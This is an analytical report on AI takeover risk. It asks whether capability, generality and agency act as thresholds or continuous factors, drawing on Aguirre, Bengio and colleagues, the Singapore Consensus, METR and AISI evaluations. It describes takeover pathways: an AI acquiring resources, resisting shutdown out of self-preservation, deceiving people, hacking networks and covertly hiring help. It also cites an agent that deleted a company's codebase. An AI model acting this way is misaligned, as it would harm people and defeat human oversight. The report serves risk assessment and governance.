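# Gates or dials: how generality, capability and agency combine into AI risk

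## Capability, generality and agency, and two questions about how they combine

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems differ in how well they do their tasks (capability), how many kinds of task they can do (generality), and how much they act without a person directing them (agency). Some researchers who worry about advanced AI think its gravest danger comes from combining these three properties. A few of them argue that people could avoid that danger and keep most of the benefits by leaving one property out. They would build a very capable system to be narrow, or a capable and general one to be passive. Whether this works depends on how the properties combine, because removing one might eliminate the danger or only reduce it.

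The best-known version of the idea comes from the physicist Anthony Aguirre, whose *Keep the Future Human* (2025) places the most acute risks where high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence overlap. This report's terms differ slightly from his. *Capability*, which he calls intelligence, is how well a system performs the tasks it can do. *Generality* is how wide a range of tasks a system can do or learn. *Agency* is how far a system pursues goals through many steps without human direction.

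### One system for each property

AlphaFold, built by Google DeepMind, predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its amino acid sequence. It is highly capable at this task but has almost no generality or agency. It cannot write a letter or play chess, and it does nothing until a researcher gives it a sequence. By Aguirre's figures, AlphaFold used only about a hundred-thousandth of the computation of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model.

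A language model small enough to run on a phone has the opposite profile. It can translate a menu, summarise an email, answer a history question and write a few lines of code, but it does none of these as well as an expert would. It is general but not very capable, and it acts only when a user prompts it.

A robotic lawn mower is an example of agency. It leaves its dock on schedule, mows the grass, turns at the boundary and goes back to charge, all without supervision. It has one job and does it about as well as a person with an ordinary mower.

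The mower also shows that agency has two parts. One is autonomy, or acting without oversight, which the mower has plenty of. The other is goal-directedness, which means choosing actions because they lead to an end and changing them when they stop doing so. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) measures agency in this second sense, by how well a system takes goal-directed actions, models their outcomes and adapts when the link between action and outcome changes. A mower that bumps into a flowerpot and turns at random scores poorly on all three. When a system has more of one part than the other, a claim about its "agency" has to specify which one it concerns.

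Agency also depends on a system's *affordances*, the actions it is able and permitted to take. A language model in a chat window can only produce text. If its operator connects it to a web browser and a bank account and lets it run in a loop, the same model becomes an agent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats autonomy as a property of the whole deployment rather than a fixed attribute of the model. Judging a system's agency therefore means considering its tools and permissions as well as the model.

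Capability and generality are also hard to keep apart. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) quotes Park and colleagues' definition of generality as the range of tasks where a system reaches a target level of performance. How general a system is then depends on the target chosen. The small language model is very general if the target is "passable" performance but has hardly any range if the target is "expert".

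Real systems are also uneven. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) points out that models in 2024 could solve complex physics problems but could not reliably count the letter *r* in "strawberry". Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, question whether even humans are truly general. Incomplete generality matters less for judging risk than it might seem, because to be dangerous a system only has to do the tasks that a particular harm requires.

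### Why the combination worries people

The harm considered here is *AI takeover*, in which AI systems gain lasting control over humanity against its will. To take over, a system would need money or computing power, and some way to avoid being shut down. It would also have to persuade or deceive people, probably break into networks, and hold on to what it gained. These tasks require many different skills, which is why generality is a concern. Governments, companies and ordinary people would resist, so the system would need enough capability to perform many of these tasks better than its opponents. It would also need agency to keep up the effort for weeks or years toward a goal that nobody assigned.

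AlphaFold has no skill at deception or hacking. The small language model could attempt a little of everything, but it would lose. The mower is persistent, but only in mowing the lawn.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) describe how generality, capability and agency could combine in one system. They define agency as the ability to change the world to achieve goals. An AI could learn persuasion, deception and programming from examples of human behaviour, or develop these skills through reinforcement learning, a method that trains a system by rewarding success. It would also have advantages that no person has, such as fast communication and the ability to run many copies of itself at once. In their account, even an agent with an innocuous goal and no hatred of humanity has reason to stay switched on and gather resources, because both help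 with almost any goal. They argue that even an ordinary human instinct for self-preservation could be a serious danger in a generalist agent with superhuman skills.

This account is persuasive for one machine acting alone, but it does not follow that one machine must have all three properties. A person could carry out a plan that a passive system wrote. A group of simple agents could also have more agency together than any one of them has alone, a possibility central to the argument of *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*.

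### Risk, and the choice of outcome

*Risk* here means the probability of an outcome multiplied by its severity. Nearly every version of takeover is enormously severe, so comparing the takeover risk of two designs mostly means comparing probabilities. Because the severity is so high, even a small remaining probability matters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a design change cuts the probability of takeover from 2 in 100 to 2 in 10,000, and that takeover kills all eight billion people, the worst case. The expected loss falls from 160 million lives to 1.6 million, which makes the change hugely worthwhile but leaves a risk far too large to ignore.

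Takeover is only one of the things that can go wrong with AI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) treats misuse, misalignment (where a system's aims diverge from those of its makers) and systemic risks separately. Two related outcomes are easy to confuse with takeover, but capability, generality and agency play different roles in them than in takeover.

In *misuse*, a person does harm with the system's help. The person supplies the goal and the persistence, so the system needs little agency, and it may need little generality either. A narrow, passive program with expert knowledge of viruses could help someone make a weapon. Aguirre himself suggests that such a program should probably face stricter scrutiny than narrow, passive programs normally would. *Superintelligence Strategy* notes that a system can be a national security concern even if it cannot fold clothes or drive a car.

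An ordinary *accident* needs no plan. A self-driving car is narrow, and it can kill a pedestrian. More capability may even lower this risk, because a better driver hits fewer people. Whether "narrow AI is safe" therefore depends on the kind of harm. The claim may be right about takeover, doubtful about accidents and plainly wrong about weapons.

### Shape and zero point

People who argue about the three properties usually conflate two questions. The question of *shape* is whether risk jumps at some level of a property or rises continuously as a system gains more of it. The question of the *zero point* is whether any risk remains when a system lacks the property entirely.

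A property is a *gate*, or threshold, if it has no effect on the risk below some level and its full effect above that level. It is a *dial* if every increase changes the risk somewhat. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a framework for governing AI agents, treats systems with more capabilities as riskier and in need of stricter controls, which is close to the dial view.

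A dial, like a gate, can set risk to zero when a property is missing. The plainest example is the multiplicative model, which makes risk proportional to the product of the three properties. It is a pure dial, since halving any property halves the risk. But if a system lacks a property altogether, the product is zero, so the model gives the same result as a simple gate model.

The table shows the possibilities for agency when capability and generality are held at a high level. Risk is scored from 0 to 10, and all the scores are invented for illustration.

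| Agency score | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate at 6, no risk below it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Dial, multiplicative | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Gate at 6, some risk below it | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Dial, some risk at zero | 1 | 2.8 | 4.6 | 6.4 | 8.2 | 10 |

The simple gate and the multiplicative model disagree about systems that have a little of the property. At an agency score of 4, the gate gives no risk and the multiplicative model gives a risk of 4. Many real designs that people call non-agentic probably have a little agency. Aguirre, for example, counts a system as passive if it has *very limited* ability to act without direct human involvement, even after modest modification, so a passive system can still have some agency. Such a system has a margin of safety if agency is a gate, but if agency is a dial, a proof that risk vanishes at zero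 agency doesn't show that the system is safe.

The last two rows have a floor, a *residual risk* that remains when the property is absent. A floor appears when the outcome has more than one *pathway*, a causal route with its own requirements, and at least one pathway does not require the property.

This is the difference between a necessary condition and a risk factor. Oxygen is a *necessary condition* for a log fire, because without it the fire goes out, however good the fuel. Dry wood is a *risk factor*. It makes a fire more likely and faster, but damp logs will also burn if the embers under them are hot enough. Keeping only damp wood therefore reduces a household's risk of fire but doesn't eliminate it.

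The effect of oxygen on a fire also depends on how much there is. Flames on ordinary fuels go out when oxygen falls from the usual 21 per cent of the air to very roughly 15 per cent, and above that level more oxygen makes the fire fiercer. So a necessary condition can be a gate at low levels and a dial at higher ones. Oxygen from the air is also necessary only for some kinds of fire. Gunpowder carries its own oxygen in the saltpetre and will burn in a sealed vessel. Someone who calls a system's own agency necessary for takeover is claiming, in effect, that there is no equivalent of gunpowder, meaning no pathway in which the agency comes from somewhere else, such as a human operator or another AI system.

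### What hangs on the answer

Bengio and colleagues propose Scientist AI, a non-agentic system that would explain observations and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals. In the abstract they describe it as "trustworthy and safe by design", but in the title they ask, more cautiously, whether it can offer "a Safer Path", and the two descriptions support quite different decisions.

If the absence of agency removes the risk of takeover, developers can keep making the system more capable without bringing that risk back. But if it only multiplies the risk by a small fraction, gains in capability or generality can cancel the reduction. In the multiplicative model, a design with a tenth of the agency and ten times the capability carries the same risk as the original. Such a design may still be a much better choice, but it needs monitoring and limits on access like any other powerful system,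 and somebody has to keep checking that its agency stays low.

Lawmakers face the same choice. Aguirre wants strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm without proof of fault, for systems that are highly capable, general and autonomous. A developer who can show that a system is weak, narrow or passive would face the ordinary fault-based rules instead. If the properties are gates and the law sets its limits below them, this exception would not weaken protection against takeover. If they are dials, it would lighten the duties on systems that still carry some of the risk, and lawmakers would have to decide whether that risk is small enough to accept.

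A particular system, design or rule is best judged in a fixed order. The first step is to state the claim, naming the property and the outcome, since a claim that holds for takeover can fail for misuse. The next is to find the shape of each property, which limits the formulas that can combine them, and then to choose a formula. The third is to test whether a missing property reduces the risk to zero, by looking for a pathway to the outcome that doesn't need it. The fourth is to check whether a user, a developer or further training may be able to restore the property. Any remaining protection counts as one layer among several, and the fifth step is to check those layers for shared weaknesses. The last step is to write the rule, once it is possible to say whether the system qualifies for an exemption or only for lighter duties.

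## What the published claims say

Nobody can test the claim that "narrow AI is safe" as it stands, because it doesn't specify which harm is meant or how narrow a system has to be. A defender can change either one whenever a counterexample turns up. Judging such a claim starts with restating it to specify four things: the outcome, the property that is supposed to be missing, whether the system has none of that property or only a little, and where the limit comes from. A developer can build the limit into a model through training, or an operator can impose it in deployment by withholding tools or permissions that the model could use.

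Suppose a company says its chemistry model is safe because "it isn't an agent". A testable version might be that the model has too little agency to attempt a takeover, because its operator runs it without tools and one question at a time. This version covers takeover but not chemical weapons. It allows for some agency, since training may have left the model with some tendency to pursue goals. And because the limit comes from how the model is deployed, it no longer holds once a customer connects the model to laboratory equipment.

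Aguirre has published claims of this kind, as have Bengio and colleagues. Another appears in the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, which came out of an April 2025 meeting of researchers, companies and government institutes. A second meeting in May 2026 led to a new edition with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries.

These texts are not independent. Both Singapore editions reprint Aguirre's diagram of the three overlapping properties. Yoshua Bengio sat on the steering committee of the 2026 edition, as did Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. Bengio and colleagues also credit Tegmark and the AI researcher David Krueger with the frameworks behind their own account. Agreement among the texts is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among groups that worked separately.

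### Gate wording and dial wording

Each text has some wording that suggests a gate, or at least a necessary condition, and some that suggests a dial.

| Text | Gate wording | Dial wording |
|---|---|---|
| Aguirre | Tools outside the triple intersection pose risks, but "not existential threats to human agency and civilization" | Systems with two of the properties have "wider application but higher risk" than systems with one |
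| Bengio and colleagues | Dangerous agency requires all three "pillars" | Each pillar is "a matter of degree" |
| Singapore Consensus, both editions | A superhuman self-driving car poses "negligible" loss-of-control risk because its generality is low | Risks "generally increase" with high autonomy, generality and intelligence |

Aguirre uses "Gates" differently from this report, to mean barriers that governments would put up against smarter-than-human general AI, chiefly by capping the computation that goes into it. People choose where to put a barrier, but the point at which danger begins, if there is one, is a matter of fact. Speed limits are useful even though the danger of driving rises smoothly with speed. Similarly, Aguirre's case for closing the Gates could hold even if generality, capability and agency are all dials. His assurance about tools would then be harder to defend, because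 a tool just below the barrier would carry almost as much risk as a system just above it.

He qualifies this assurance. In the chapter *Engineering the future*, he counts an auction-bidding bot and the Go-playing program AlphaGo among the least problematic systems, but he expects systems with two of the properties to need major efforts to manage. He compares a tool to a chainsaw rather than a pet tiger, because it isn't inherently unsafe but can still be dangerous. His first answer to whether society could manage such tools is "a clear…maybe", and he later settles on "probably", provided they stay about as powerful as the most advanced systems of March 2025. The Singapore contributors reported in 2026 that frontier systems had gained in autonomy, generality and intelligence, so a tool built at today's frontier may already be too powerful to meet his condition.

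Aguirre also wants any tool with some autonomy to come with a guarantee, meaning a probability for a given failure and a reason to believe that number. He hopes formal proofs can bring the probability close to zero. This standard allows a small remaining risk, so it is more consistent with a dial than with a promise that the risk is gone.

Bengio and colleagues describe the three pillars as "a matter of degree", which leaves open how the danger depends on them. The danger could still appear abruptly at a threshold, just as water freezes at a particular temperature. Elsewhere in the paper, they come closer to describing a dial when they argue that the risks of agentic AI scale with capabilities and computing power. Their statement that all three pillars are required implies only that the danger is zero when any one is missing. These claims are all consistent with the multiplicative model,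 in which each property is both a dial and a necessary condition.

Bengio and colleagues draw a weaker conclusion than their argument implies. If the dangers need all three pillars, removing any one should eliminate those dangers, but they conclude only that it would be enough to "mitigate most categories of loss-of-control risk". The word "most" allows for routes that need fewer than three. They also restrict two pillars in their design for Scientist AI, despite having argued that removing one is enough, because they think safety calls for redundancy, particularly with something like agency that comes in degrees. The second restriction would be unnecessary if they could be certain that the first had reduced its pillar to zero.

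The Singapore Consensus uses the dial wording for risks in general, which it says increase with each property, and the gate wording for loss of control, so the two don't contradict each other. Its self-driving car example is about loss of control, not accidents, and it describes that risk as negligible. It describes AlphaFold and a robotic lawn mower as easy to control, and systems with all three properties as the hardest to align or control.

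That pattern would fit a steep dial as well as a gate. Using invented numbers, if each property is scored from 0 to 10 and the scores are multiplied, a car with 9 for intelligence, 9 for autonomy and 0.1 for generality gets 8.1, while a system with 9 for all three gets 729. The car's risk is then about 1 per cent of the other system's, which many people would call negligible, even though the calculation has no gate. An example with middling generality, such as an agent that can do all of a company's office work but nothing else, would distinguish a gate from a dial better than a car can.

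The most consistent dial account comes from Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*. They divide systems into five levels by how much of a program's behaviour the model controls. At the lowest level, the program prints the model's output. At successively higher levels, the model chooses between branches of the program, decides how to use tools, decides whether to continue with another step, and finally writes and runs new code. They then examine how 14 values, from accuracy to truthfulness, would fare as autonomy rises. They conclude that risks to people grow as users cede control, though some benefits, such as efficiency, can grow too.

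In this account, even the lowest level of autonomy carries some risk, because a model that only prints text can print falsehoods. Risk also rises in something like a step near the top. On the first four levels, developers control which code the agent can reach and can, for instance, block it from communicating with third parties. An agent that writes its own code may create security breaches that its developers never foresaw, and Mitchell and colleagues want nobody to build agents at this level.

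Mitchell and colleagues argue for the upward slope from product descriptions, industry surveys, case studies and news articles, not from a count of incidents. The harms they consider are also much broader than takeover, and include leaked data and lost jobs as well as deaths. A slope for that mixture is weak evidence about the slope for takeover, so they could be right that harm to people is a dial even if Aguirre is right that takeover has a threshold.

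### Two different sets of three

Aguirre and the Singapore contributors list autonomy, generality and intelligence, while Bengio and colleagues list affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence. The lists share the term "intelligence" but divide an AI system's properties differently.

| Aspect of the system | Aguirre and the Singapore Consensus | Bengio and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| How well it does its tasks | Intelligence | Intelligence |
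| How many kinds of task it can do | Generality | Intelligence |
| Whether it pursues goals | Autonomy | Goal-directedness |
| What it is able and permitted to do | Autonomy | Affordances |

Bengio and colleagues treat a narrow system as one whose intelligence is limited to a small range, so generality is not a separate pillar. Aguirre defines autonomy as independence of action, which does not separate a system's goals from what it can affect.

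In Aguirre's scheme, a self-driving car lies outside the dangerous region because it lacks one of the three properties, generality. In the scheme of Bengio and colleagues, it has all three pillars: a goal (reaching the destination), affordances (the steering and brakes) and narrow intelligence. The car is therefore not exempt under the argument that danger requires all three, and its safety depends on how limited its intelligence is. Bengio and colleagues accept this, writing that the risks of agency "cannot be entirely eliminated even in narrow AI systems", that such systems might collude with one another, and that people might still operate them safely if the chance of losing control is small enough.

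The two judgements are nearly the same for an actual car, since "negligible" and "sufficiently small" both mean low but not zero, but they differ more as the basis for a rule. A legislator who wants to exempt narrow systems can cite Aguirre and the Singapore Consensus. Bengio and colleagues offer much better support for exempting systems without goals, whether narrow or general.

The lists also treat confinement differently. A highly capable general agent with a strong goal might run on a computer with no connection to anything else. Aguirre would probably call this agent passive, because it can hardly act on its own. Bengio and colleagues would say that it has almost no affordances but is fully goal-directed, which is a more useful description for someone deciding whether to connect the computer to a network.

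### None or a little, in the model or around it

Whether a system can lack a property altogether depends on how strictly one defines the property. Bengio and colleagues call a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. A chess program qualifies, because it prefers winning to losing. So does a classifier (a program that sorts items into categories) whose developer has artificially given one category twice the weight of another. A classifier that only learns the probabilities in its data does not qualify, and neither does a language model that has only learned to predict human text.

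This gives "no goals" a clear meaning but makes the condition hard to meet. Most chatbots fail it because, after training them to predict text, developers use instruction tuning and training on human feedback, which typically add goals. Even a plain text predictor, which has no goals of its own, can be part of a system that behaves as if it had one. If a surrounding program writes a goal into every prompt, the model's replies will resemble what a person with that goal would have written. A claim about a "non-agentic" system is therefore ambiguous unless it is clear whether "system" refers to the model or the deployment.

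The two Singapore editions give different answers to this. Both follow the passage about the three properties with a research direction for limiting each one:

| Property to limit | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Train "minimally-agentic" systems that lack agency | Restrict what an agent can affect, for example by sandboxing |
| Generality | Confine a system to one domain, through unlearning or by distilling a specialised model | Use unlearning to suppress knowledge in particular high-risk domains |
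| Intelligence | Limit intelligence within a domain | Match a system's intelligence to the difficulty and danger of the task |

For autonomy, the 2025 edition recommends a model with little agency. The 2026 edition assumes the agent exists and recommends putting it in a *sandbox*, an environment that limits what its actions can affect. Its example is an AI agent that deleted a software company's entire codebase in July 2025. A sandbox would have limited the damage without making the agent less likely to attempt the deletion. In Bengio and colleagues' terms, the recommended limit has moved from goal-directedness to affordances, although the heading still refers to autonomy. Elsewhere, the 2026 edition describes non-agentic systems as guardrails that could check an agent's proposed actions and block them.

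A model that has unlearned how to make biological weapons may be less useful to a terrorist, but it can still write code, persuade people and plan. It has lost some generality but is still a general system. This kind of unlearning is aimed at misuse, and it would support a claim about takeover only if the lost capability happened to be one that takeover requires. The contributors also caution that methods for avoiding hazardous capabilities are not always reliable or competitive in practice.

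Bengio's position has become more precise over the same period, mainly through his work with the nonprofit LawZero. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a non-technical overview that he co-wrote, keeps the three pillars and still calls each a matter of degree. It describes the plan as limiting affordances and goal-directedness while pursuing intelligence. "Limiting" is more modest than "eliminating", which Bengio and colleagues had used in 2025, but the subtitle, "Safe by Design, by Not Desiring", still suggests a system with no goals.

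A more technical paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio and 15 co-authors, 2026), followed in June. It offers guarantees against misalignment and agency that arise inside the Predictor, a system that makes predictions without a stake in the result. According to the abstract, these guarantees do not rule out using the Predictor as part of an agentic system. LawZero's press release, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), similarly describes an AI that predicts "without pursuing goals of its own", which does not exclude goals that a user supplies.

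Bengio's recent work proposes building AI without agency so that it doesn't develop aims its makers didn't intend. The guarantee applies to the system itself and doesn't cover what happens in deployment. Sandboxing and similar restrictions would have to cover that, so Bengio's work and the 2026 Singapore edition are better read as proposals for different layers than as rival accounts of how to limit agency.

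### Claims that are true by definition

Bengio and colleagues call an entity agentic only if it has affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence. Removing any one of them therefore eliminates agency by definition, and no experiment could show otherwise. They also claim that the dangers they describe need all three, which is an empirical claim only if the description of the dangers doesn't already assume an agent.

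The word "takeover" can hide the same problem. If it means that an AI pursues control and gets it, then a system without goals cannot take over, however powerful it is. Suppose governments hand more and more decisions to a forecasting system without goals, until no official has the knowledge or legal authority to overrule it. People would then have lost control, but this would not count as a takeover under that definition because nothing pursued control.

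The way takeover is defined can hide other risks of losing control. Suppose, using invented numbers, that humanity has a 6% chance of permanently losing control, with 4 percentage points coming from AI systems that pursue control and 2 from every other route. A ban on goal-directed systems would remove the 4 points, and its supporters could truthfully announce that the risk of takeover, as they define it, was gone. But if governments then felt safe enough to rely much more heavily on passive systems, and the risk from other routes rose from 2% to 5%, the total would have fallen only from 6% to 5%, a far smaller improvement than the announcement suggested.

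Aguirre introduces "Tool AI" as AI that is a controllable tool for human use, so "Tool AI is controllable" is true by definition. But a particular system that is very capable and general may not belong in this category, even if its developer describes it as passive. Aguirre warns in a footnote that pushing hard on any one of the three properties tends to raise the others, and that it may be hard to build an extremely general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous.

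"Narrow" can also work this way. If a narrow system is defined as one that lacks the skills needed for a takeover, then no narrow system can take over, and the hard part is deciding which systems are narrow. Even a superhuman self-driving car, which seems clearly narrow, may be hard to classify. Aguirre notes that driving is narrow only in name, because a car needs extensive knowledge of the world to be reliable enough for the road. A manufacturer might get that knowledge by building the car's software on a large general model, in which case the software might be able to do many other jobs even though the car has only one.

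The remedy is to describe the outcome without mentioning the property under test. For agency, the outcome could be that people permanently lose the ability to change who or what governs them. The claim that a system without goals cannot cause this could then be wrong, and the forecasting system in the example above is a reason to think it is wrong.

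## Deciding whether each property acts as a gate or a dial

Once a claim names its outcome, we need to determine how the chance of that outcome changes as a system gains more of one property. Because nobody can stage a takeover to measure this, the evidence comes from tasks that resemble parts of one, such as breaking into a simulated network or doing a day's programming without help. These tasks can show whether success increases suddenly or gradually as the property increases, but they are a poor guide to how much of each property a real takeover would need.

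### Capability and long chains of steps

Suppose a plan has *n* steps, all of which must succeed, and each step succeeds with probability *p* regardless of what happened before. The probabilities multiply, so the whole plan succeeds with probability *pⁿ*. The table applies this to a plan of 32 steps, with invented values of *p*.

| Chance of success at each step | Chance of completing all 32 | Average steps completed before a failure |
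|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3% | 8.7 |
| 95% | 19% | 15.3 |
| 98% | 52% | 23.3 |
| 99% | 72% | 27.2 |

From the top row to the bottom, reliability at each step rises by a tenth, while the chance of completing the plan rises about twentyfold. Now suppose that each new generation of a model halves its error rate per step, from 16% to 8%, 4%, 2% and 1%. Its chance of completing the plan rises from 0.4% to 7%, 27%, 52% and 72%. Capability is a dial here, since every generation makes the same proportional improvement. But because the plan is long, someone who counted only completed plans would see almost no success at first and then a rapid rise, and might conclude that the model had passed a gate.

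One real test also has 32 steps. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, built The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a corporate network that it estimates would take a human 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. Mythos completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 and never finished. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later version of Mythos finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

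The average number of steps completed rose by only about a third from Opus 4.6 to Mythos, although finished attempts alone suggest a gate between them. If all steps were equally hard, a model would need to succeed at 96.3% of steps to finish 30% of attempts, and at 98.4% to finish 60%. A gain of about two percentage points in per-step reliability could therefore explain the difference between the two versions of Mythos. Luck could also explain it, because a model that finishes 3 of 10 attempts might have a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

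The steps are probably not equally hard. If they were, Opus 4.6, which averaged 16 steps, should have finished about a fifth of its attempts, and the first version of Mythos, which averaged 22, should have finished nearly half. Opus 4.6 finished none and Mythos finished 30%. With so few attempts, chance could explain both shortfalls, but so could a few difficult steps that stopped most of the runs. In that case, success would depend mainly on the skills those steps require, and a model that acquired one of them could improve abruptly.

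The steps are also not independent. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) cites experiments in which earlier mistakes made later ones more likely in models that answer without first reasoning at length. Qwen3, in its reasoning mode, was still fairly accurate after 100 turns.

The models could also recover from some mistakes on AISI's test. They could use up to 100 million tokens, the small units of text that models read and write, and they generally got further the more they used. The test had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm. Assuming that every error ends the attempt is therefore too harsh for this test, although it may be about right for a network whose staff are watching it.

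### How quickly success falls on longer tasks

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, looks for a gate differently. It records how long skilled people take on many software tasks, then fits a curve to a model's success on tasks of different lengths. The model's *50% time horizon* is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate, and its *80% time horizon* is the shorter length at which the curve predicts an 80% success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that these lengths refer to human working time, not how long the model can run on its own.

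A model's 50% and 80% horizons differ because its success rate declines gradually as tasks get longer. If it could do every task below some length and none above it, the two horizons would be the same. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) calculated the gap for a model that has the same chance of failing in each minute of human work. Its success rate halves each time the task length increases by a fixed amount, so its 80% horizon is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about 0.32, of its 50% horizon. The calculation is the same as for the chain of equal steps, with minutes in place of steps.

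| Pattern of success | 50% horizon divided by 80% horizon |
|---|---|
| Sharp gate at one task length | 1 |
| Constant failure rate | 3.1 |
| Models in METR's first study | 4 to 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, original task suite | 10.7 |

METR's first study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that models' 50% success horizons were 4 to 6 times as long as their 80% horizons. For Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, METR estimated horizons of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80% on its original task suite. The model's success rate therefore declines much more gradually with task length than it would with a constant failure rate, whereas a gate would produce a sharp drop.

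The ratio for Opus 4.5 is uncertain because the suite had few long tasks. METR's 95% confidence interval for the 50% horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. Even the bottom of that range gives a ratio of 4 if the 80% horizon is right. METR (2026) later listed the mix of tasks as a major source of error, with only about 230 tasks covering lengths from one second to more than 20 hours.

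By February 2026, Ord no longer assumed a constant failure rate. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he wrote that a new analysis by Gus Hamilton had persuaded him that the rate falls as a task continues, so models do better on very long tasks than he had thought and worse on short ones. He also warned that two curves that fit METR's data about equally well can differ twentyfold in the task length at which a model succeeds 99% of the time. This matters for takeover because a system that expected only one chance might wait until it was very likely to succeed, and we know least about the curve at high success rates.

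But a gradual curve for a whole suite can hide gates in individual tasks. METR found that, among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The average success rate across these tasks is roughly one half, even though GPT-5 was consistent on most of them.

Repeated runs can separate the two cases. Suppose a model succeeds half the time on tasks of a given length. If it has a 50% chance on every task, it will succeed twice in a row on a quarter of them. If it always succeeds on half the tasks and always fails on the rest, it will succeed twice in a row on half of them. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) formalized this idea and proved that the usual curve, built from one success rate per task length, cannot rule out a failure rate that rises during a task. Hamilton's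 finding may therefore reflect differences between tasks, a possibility Ord himself raised in a 2025 footnote.

Zhao then reanalysed METR's repeated runs. In the older data, the results for all five leading models counted against a failure rate that stays level or falls. In the newer data, this result disappeared for all ten leading models when Zhao kept only tasks that METR had timed with people. The result also depends on assumptions that the data cannot verify, and Zhao, the preprint's only author, states that AI assistants did much of the mathematics and wrote the code. It is safer to conclude that METR's average curve should not stand in for the curve of any particular plan. A takeover plan that a model cannot carry out today could become feasible more abruptly than the average suggests.

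### Sudden abilities and all-or-nothing scores

Researchers have debated a similar question about how language models' abilities change as the models grow. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability "emergent" if small models lacked it and larger ones had it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the small models. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from the scoring. If a model must get all *n* digits of a sum right to earn a mark, and gets each digit right with probability *p*, its score is roughly *pⁿ*, which stays near zero and then climbs steeply as *p* rises. When they scored the same kind of answers by how many symbols were wrong, performance improved smoothly.

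Their argument doesn't cover every case. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported in 2024 that models did no better than guessing on some tasks until their error in predicting training text fell below a certain value, even when the scoring gave partial credit. Some abilities may therefore have real thresholds, even if many others only appear to.

A sudden jump in capability can be an artefact of all-or-nothing scoring and still be dangerous. If emptying a bank's accounts takes 32 steps, the bank loses money only when an attacker completes all of them. All-or-nothing scoring is therefore the right way to estimate the loss, but it gives poor warning. The partial score gives better warning. In AISI's test, it had reached half the steps before any model finished.

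To demonstrate a real step in capability, a researcher would have to show a jump in both partial scores and completions between closely spaced versions of a model, on the same tasks and with the same computing budget. AISI's results don't meet this standard. For example, no model could solve any of its expert-level hacking puzzles before April 2025, and Mythos solved 73% a year later, but many models came out in between.

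AISI also found that Mythos and GPT-5.5 exceeded its earlier trend, in which the length of hacking tasks that models could complete doubled every 4.7 months. It could not tell whether this was an isolated break or the start of a faster trend. Current evidence therefore favours treating capability as a dial whose effect can rise very steeply, especially for long plans.

### Generality and the missing skill

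The number of tasks a system can do is a poor guide to whether it could carry out a plan that needs several particular skills, because the number doesn't show which skills the system lacks.

OpenAI's internal figures show how uneven the skills can be. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimates that its coding agents succeed without help 79% of the time at monitoring a model's training, 35% at launching that training, and 25% at writing the code that serves a finished model to users. Suppose, for illustration, that a project needs each job done once and that success at one doesn't affect the others. An agent working alone would complete the project about 7% of the time. If it never failed at monitoring, its best skill, that would rise to 9%. Doubling its success rate at writing the serving code, its weakest skill, would raise it to 14%, and giving that job to an engineer who never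 fails at it would raise it to 28%.

A system's weakest skill limits the plan, unless the system can obtain a better one from others. A system with money could pay a contractor who doesn't know what the work is for. It could also persuade a volunteer or hand the job to a more specialised AI. An assessment of a narrow system must therefore cover its own skills, the skills it could obtain from others, and whether it could pass as an ordinary customer while obtaining them.

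For a single plan, a required skill acts as a gate if the system lacks it and cannot obtain it, because strength in other skills doesn't make up for it. But takeover could happen in many ways, and different plans need different skills. With ten relevant skills and a separate plan for every possible set of four, there would be 210 plans. The table shows the share of these hypothetical plans that a system has the skills for as it gains more of the ten.

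| Skills the system has | Plans it can carry out alone | Plans open to it if it can borrow one skill |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5% | 12% |
| 5 | 2% | 26% |
| 6 | 7% | 45% |
| 7 | 17% | 67% |
| 8 | 33% | 87% |
| 9 | 60% | 100% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% |

Each plan has its own gates, but the share of open plans rises with every skill added, so generality is a dial across all plans. Borrowing skills matters most to narrower systems. A system with four skills of its own has one plan open to it, but 25 if it can borrow a fifth skill.

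The example assumes that all skills are equally important. If all 210 plans required the same skill, such as avoiding shutdown, lacking it would rule out every plan. A developer who claims that a narrow system cannot take over should be able to name such a skill and explain why nobody would or could supply it.

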